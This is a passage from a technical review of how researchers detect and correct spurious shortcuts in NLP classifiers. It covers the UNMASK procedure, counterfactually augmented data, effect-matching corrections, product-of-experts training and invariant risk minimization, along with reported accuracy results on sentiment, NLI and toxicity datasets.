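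The overlap and negation results are only partly the independent rediscovery of known shortcuts that Ravuru and Srivastava describe. The first-stage prompt includes word overlap and length ratios as examples of what the code may compute, and GPT-4o was probably trained on published research about the negation clue. The statistics and edits still had to confirm the proposals, but the run is a weak test of whether the procedure would find something that nobody had thought of.

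### Why no sentiment word counted as a shortcut

The procedure gave a very different result for sentiment. On both SST-2 and IMDb, the ten top-scoring patterns were all lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Their average odds ratios were about 5, higher than those of most NLI patterns. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns occurred often enough to test with edits. BERT used none of these, and its probabilities changed by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDb.

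Ravuru and Srivastava expected this. They chose sentiment as a case where the causal check should find nothing, because sentiment words express what the task measures and so are not spurious. But the result is partly due to how the edits work. If a review calls a film "terrible", an edit that removes the word has to keep the review negative, either by substituting a phrase such as "a waste of two hours" or by relying on the review's other complaints. The classifier can still use that remaining criticism to predict "negative". The instructions for NLI tell GPT-4o not to use a simple synonym, but even a thorough rewrite must express the same opinion.

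A change close to zero therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words when the text expresses the same sentiment in other ways. It doesn't show that BERT makes no use of sentiment words, though one passage of the paper describes them as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore". Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" would test whether BERT uses them, but it would also change the true label. The near-zero result is more useful as a check on the method, since it shows that GPT-4o's rewriting doesn't always produce a large effect.

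Haraguchi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about similar words. They ran Amazon product reviews through a RoBERTa model trained on the sentiment of tweets. The model predicted "negative" for 97.5% of reviews containing "worst", and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 25.4 points lower on those reviews than on all reviews. "Excellent", "Perfect" and "poor" also met their definition of a shortcut. Many reviews labeled neutral contain both praise and criticism, and Haraguchi and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds to one opinion and ignores the rest. Mixed reviews are probably harder for any classifier, so the lower score alone doesn't prove that the classifier does so.

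The two results can both be right because they come from different texts. For NLI, UNMASK edits examples that already have the label associated with the pattern. If it did the same for sentiment, it tested the effect of "worst" only in negative reviews, where relying on the word gives the right answer. A positive review such as "My worst fear was a dull sequel, but this one is a joy" would be a better test. Changing "My worst fear was" to "I had expected" keeps the review positive, so if the probability of "positive" rises sharply, the classifier was relying on "worst" despite the context.

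The zero result also doesn't show that a classifier trained on film reviews has no shortcuts. Ross and colleagues found that their classifier relied on written scores such as 7/10, but no such pattern was among the ten that UNMASK selected for IMDb. Ranking patterns by how well they predict the label favours sentiment words, so the selection can leave out the spurious features that an analyst wants to find.

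### Insults, names of groups and patterns that code cannot express

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns it found contained names of religious, racial or other groups that the dataset's creators had annotated, although GPT-4o did not see those annotations. Removing such patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. When GPT-4o removed the patterns jointly, all ten had a significant effect on both BERT and RoBERTa. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

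The largest effect, a drop of 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults often make a comment toxic, just as "terrible" often makes a review negative, so the causal check can't tell a spurious feature from a genuine one. To make that distinction, UNMASK mostly relies on GPT-4o's initial judgement of whether a pattern should affect the label. The check found a large effect for insults and almost none for sentiment words, although both express the label. One possible reason is that removing the insult really made some comments less toxic. The human audit covered only five edits for each pattern, too few to rule this out.

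Ravuru and Srivastava note that the procedure can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. In the helpfulness example, no list of words would capture how cheerful a review is. The word-based methods have the same limitation, and DISCO's experiments covered only sequences of consecutive words.

When no pattern is significant, the reason may be unclear. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first step alone to pairs of chatbot answers where people had preferred one to the other. Among answers to maths problems, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 in favour of the preferred answer. In another part of the dataset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 proposed patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether those answers contained no surface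 clues or only clues that their code could not express.

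## What happens when a classifier is corrected using these findings

If a classifier relies on a shortcut, correcting for it should make the classifier more accurate on texts where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers measure this as out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data where the correlations differ from those in the training data) or worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst). A successful correction should usually also lower accuracy on ordinary data, where the shortcut helped. Correcting a classifier therefore tests whether it relied on the shortcut, though accuracy can rise for other reasons too.

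### Training on edited texts

One correction is to train the classifier on pairs of texts that differ only in what determines the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a sports film and raised the review's rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Researchers call the combined original and revised texts counterfactually augmented data.

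A review of a horror film still mentions horror after the revision, but it has the opposite label. In the combined data, "horror" therefore occurs about equally often with both labels. Linear classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews used "horror" and "romantic" as strong clues to sentiment, but one trained on both sets did not.

The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 original and 1,700 revised reviews. Each cell gives their accuracies in that order.

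| Test texts | Linear classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% / 83.7% | 90.2% / 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 54.3% / 87.3% | 86.1% / 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% / 77.1% | 80.0% / 85.1% |
| Tweets | 61.2% / 66.5% | 79.3% / 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% / 87.6% | 85.3% / 89.4% |

The gains on revised film reviews are the largest but the least informative, because the same editing process produced the training and test texts. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, since nobody edited those texts. Adding the revised reviews to the training data helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons on these three sources, which covered five types of classifier.

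Editing a review by hand took workers about five minutes, so *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automated the process. The method looks for words whose nearest match in a sentence with the opposite label has almost the same context. It replaces these words with antonyms and reverses the label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive example when "boring" is changed to "interesting". The word "free" had counted against a book because it was common in negative Kindle reviews, and its weight shrank from −1.41 to −0.92.

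Training a linear classifier with automatically edited film reviews raised its accuracy on human-edited texts from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 81.6% to 74.2%. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the classifier relying less on spurious words, which still help on the original test set. That can't be the full explanation, because training on human edits raised accuracy on edited texts further, to 86.9%, without lowering accuracy on the originals (81.8%). Some of the automatic edits were probably wrong. When people chose the words to replace, the method reached 85.7% on edited texts and 77.3% on the originals.

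### Edits that are too narrow

The results for natural language inference are less encouraging. In an example from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), the premise describes two children eating a pizza. An editor changes the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "drinking something", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Every word except the verb appears once with each label, so a classifier that counts words would learn from this pair to use only the verb, and could miss a contradiction where "two" becomes "three". Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that such incomplete edits can do more harm than good if the edited features carry too little of the relevant information.

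In one experiment, RoBERTa was trained on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of them produced by a single kind of edit. Compared with training on unedited examples, training on inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on new replacements but lowered it on all five other kinds of edit.

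On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested. Only about 7% of those training examples came from the edited data, so a large supply of ordinary examples may prevent the harm. Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while holding the number of SNLI examples constant.

Edits can strengthen a known shortcut. The crowd workers who revised SNLI often used negation to create contradictions, so negation was more closely associated with that label in the edited data than in the original data. On MultiNLI examples that contain negation but are not contradictions, training on the edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the same amount of original data.

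Another problem is that edited texts add training data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) added edited versions to 1,700 SNLI examples, making 8,300 in total. This improved RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI, but 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples worked just as well. The edits roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500, and the ordinary examples contained 60,200. More varied wording could therefore explain the improvement, even if the classifier still used a shortcut.

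### Matching a feature's real effect

Some features suspected of being spurious do affect the label, but less than they affect the classifier's prediction. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) gives the example of a score such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is clearly negative but is useful when the rest is ambiguous. Bansal and Sharma therefore estimate how much the feature changes the true label when the rest of the text stays the same, and train the classifier so that the feature changes its prediction by that amount.

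Their estimate has two parts:

effect = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of α(Z) · [Y − g(Z)]

Here Z is the whole text, X is the text without the feature, 1 means the feature is present and 0 means it is absent, Y is the true label, and g is a trained classifier's prediction. The first average is the effect the classifier has learned, which is too large if the classifier overuses the feature. The second average uses the classifier's errors to correct that estimate. The weight α is largest for texts where the presence or absence of the feature is surprising, such as a comment that contains "kill" but no other violent language.

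The usual way to get α is to divide by a propensity score. If "kill" has a 1% chance of appearing in a particular kind of comment, each such comment that contains it gets a weight of 100, so a few comments can dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to learn α directly, by minimising the average of α(Z)² − 2[α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)]. In one artificial test with a true effect of 0.50, the average error was 0.02 with this method, 0.17 with no correction and 0.31 with propensity scores.

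They then copy the training texts, add or remove the feature, and assign new labels, changing the label more often when the feature's estimated effect is larger. The table shows BERT's results for comments with the word "kill" and for film reviews with a score. Each cell gives the accuracy on all texts, then the average accuracy over four groups defined by the label and whether the feature is present.

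| Training | Toxic comments, "kill" | Film reviews, high score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% / 65.2% | 89.0% / 56.3% |
| Effect set to the estimate | 79.7% / 66.3% | 89.4% / 63.4% |
| Effect set to zero | 78.9% / 65.9% | 89.3% / 68.0% |
| Feature deleted from the text | 78.4% / 66.0% | 78.7% / 76.8% |

Bansal and Sharma argue that forcing a useful feature's effect to zero lowers accuracy. Their results for "kill" support this, but the difference is less than a point. For film scores, setting the effect to zero barely lowered overall accuracy and gave a better group average than using the estimated effect. Deleting the score lowered accuracy by ten points, but it also removed information from the ambiguous reviews.

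The correction was also far from complete. On negative reviews with a high score, accuracy rose from 6% to only 15% when Bansal and Sharma used the estimated effect, compared with 79% when they deleted the score. The estimate for film scores may be wrong, since they acknowledge their causal assumptions may not hold for those reviews.

### Correcting patterns that UNMASK found

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods for correcting BERT and RoBERTa using the patterns from their automatic search. One, called a product of experts, adds a small model that receives only the patterns. Training combines the two models' predictions, so the main classifier gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. The best version for natural language inference also reweights the examples to balance patterns and labels.

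Another method, deep feature reweighting, groups training examples by their label and whether they contain a pattern. It then retrains only the network's last layer, using an equal number of examples from each group. Normally people have to label the groups, but here the code for each pattern labels them automatically.

For natural language inference, the product of experts with reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, from 52.4%, which is close to chance, to 65.0%. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained only 4.1 points.

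The methods ranked differently on toxic comments. Retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that an earlier study reached with hand-made group labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The product of experts with reweighting reached only 64.7% in the worst group.

On natural language inference, retraining the last layer did no better than standard training, probably because it could not undo word-overlap patterns spread through the rest of the network. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. If Ravuru and Srivastava had tried only this method, they might have wrongly concluded that BERT didn't depend on overlap.

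Zhou and Zhu (2025) also avoid group labels in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*. They use counterfactual reasoning to select features and reweight the training examples. They report the best results among methods without group labels, and in some cases results competitive with those of methods that use them.

### Training on data where the shortcut varies

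Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs no list of suspect patterns. It requires training data from at least two environments, such as different websites, in which the shortcut predicts the label to different degrees. Standard training pools the data, while IRM penalises a classifier if a different version of it would work better in one of the environments. Grunenwald and colleagues used this common approximation:

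loss = sum over environments e of { R_e(f) + λ · [slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1]² }

R_e is the average loss in environment e, f is the classifier's score for a label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies every score, so a nonzero slope means more confident or less confident predictions would fit that environment better.

The word inserted into the film descriptions matched the genre 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that used only this word would learn from the pooled data to be 80% confident, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so it would incur a penalty in both. The plot predicts the genre equally well in each environment, so a classifier that uses the plot can avoid the penalty.

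They tested IRM on three tasks, with shortcuts that arose in each of the three ways described earlier, then reversed those shortcuts in the test data. The table shows the results for film genres.

| Source of the shortcut | Usual correlation: standard / IRM | Reversed correlation: standard / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Label produces the feature | 81.2% / 79.0% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Common cause | 74.0% / 71.8% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
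| Selection | 79.4% / 71.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

Across all nine combinations of task and source, IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the correlation was reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when it was not. One would expect this pattern if the classifier had stopped using the shortcut.

The size of the gains depends on the experiment's design. In some of these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues added wrong labels, which made classifiers more likely to rely on the shortcut. When they tried different penalty strengths on news topics with correct labels and a shortcut produced by the label, their usual λ = 100 lowered accuracy under the reversed correlation from 80.7% to 73.3%. In the same search, IRM also did worse than standard training in every common-cause setting, contrary to the main results. The search and the main experiments presumably used different shortcut strengths. Grunenwald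 and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on data with altered correlations, which someone correcting a real classifier might not have.

They then tried a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and occupation in online biographies. They sampled the biographies to make this link stronger in one environment than in the other, and reversed the link in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of occupations rose from 43.4% to 78.8%, but for attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

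A stronger penalty made the classifier less sensitive to actors' names in film reviews but worse at judging sentiment. With λ = 100, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on the original reviews. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 slightly raised average accuracy across reviews with a helpful name, a misleading name or no name inserted, but reduced the names' influence much less.

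In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They warn that IRM may behave differently when the whole network is trained. Most of the shortcuts were also planted, and the researchers knew how to divide the data so that each shortcut varied between environments. They report that earlier work found little benefit from treating MultiNLI's natural genres as environments, but better results from environments built around a known bias.

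### What an improvement says about the diagnosis

Correcting a classifier for patterns that aren't spurious can also raise its worst-group accuracy. As a comparison with UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava took the ten single words most strongly associated with labels in the toxicity data. All ten were insults, which are legitimate evidence of toxicity, and none named a religious, racial or other group. Using a product of experts to correct BERT for these words raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 69.3%, compared with 66.0% when the same method used UNMASK's patterns.

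With a product of experts, using UNMASK's patterns instead of the insults raised accuracy on non-toxic comments about all eight groups and lowered it on toxic comments about all eight. BERT had apparently become less inclined to call a comment toxic because it mentioned a group, as intended, but it also missed more real abuse. Worst-group accuracy reduces these changes to one number, so it is a poor way to judge whether the diagnosis was right.

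A control correction should target features that the classifier doesn't depend on. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with the sentiment words that had failed their causal test on film reviews. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.9% with one method and to 92.0% with another. But they measured accuracy only on ordinary reviews, where removing a real shortcut wouldn't be expected to help either. An informative control would have to include reviews in which the sentiment words are misleading.

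*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that replaces words in the training texts with random ones. Replacing relevant words should reduce accuracy on texts from any source. Replacing spurious words should reduce accuracy on texts similar to the training texts, but do less harm, or even help, on texts from elsewhere.

For a linear sentiment classifier, replacing the words people had marked as relevant reduced accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words reduced it by about 10% on film reviews and raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. The results for natural language inference fit the predicted pattern less well, because replacing the other words still lowered accuracy on other datasets by 2.3% to 5.5%, compared with at least 21.3% for the relevant words. The pattern did not appear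 when a model's attention scores were used to choose the words.

The strongest support for a diagnosis is that correcting the suspected shortcut improves performance on texts where it misleads, while an equally large correction aimed at something else helps less or not at all. UNMASK's gain on HANS partly meets this standard, but the correction covered all nine patterns BERT had used, so the gain can't be credited to word overlap alone. Correcting the overlap patterns and the negation patterns separately would show how much each contributed.
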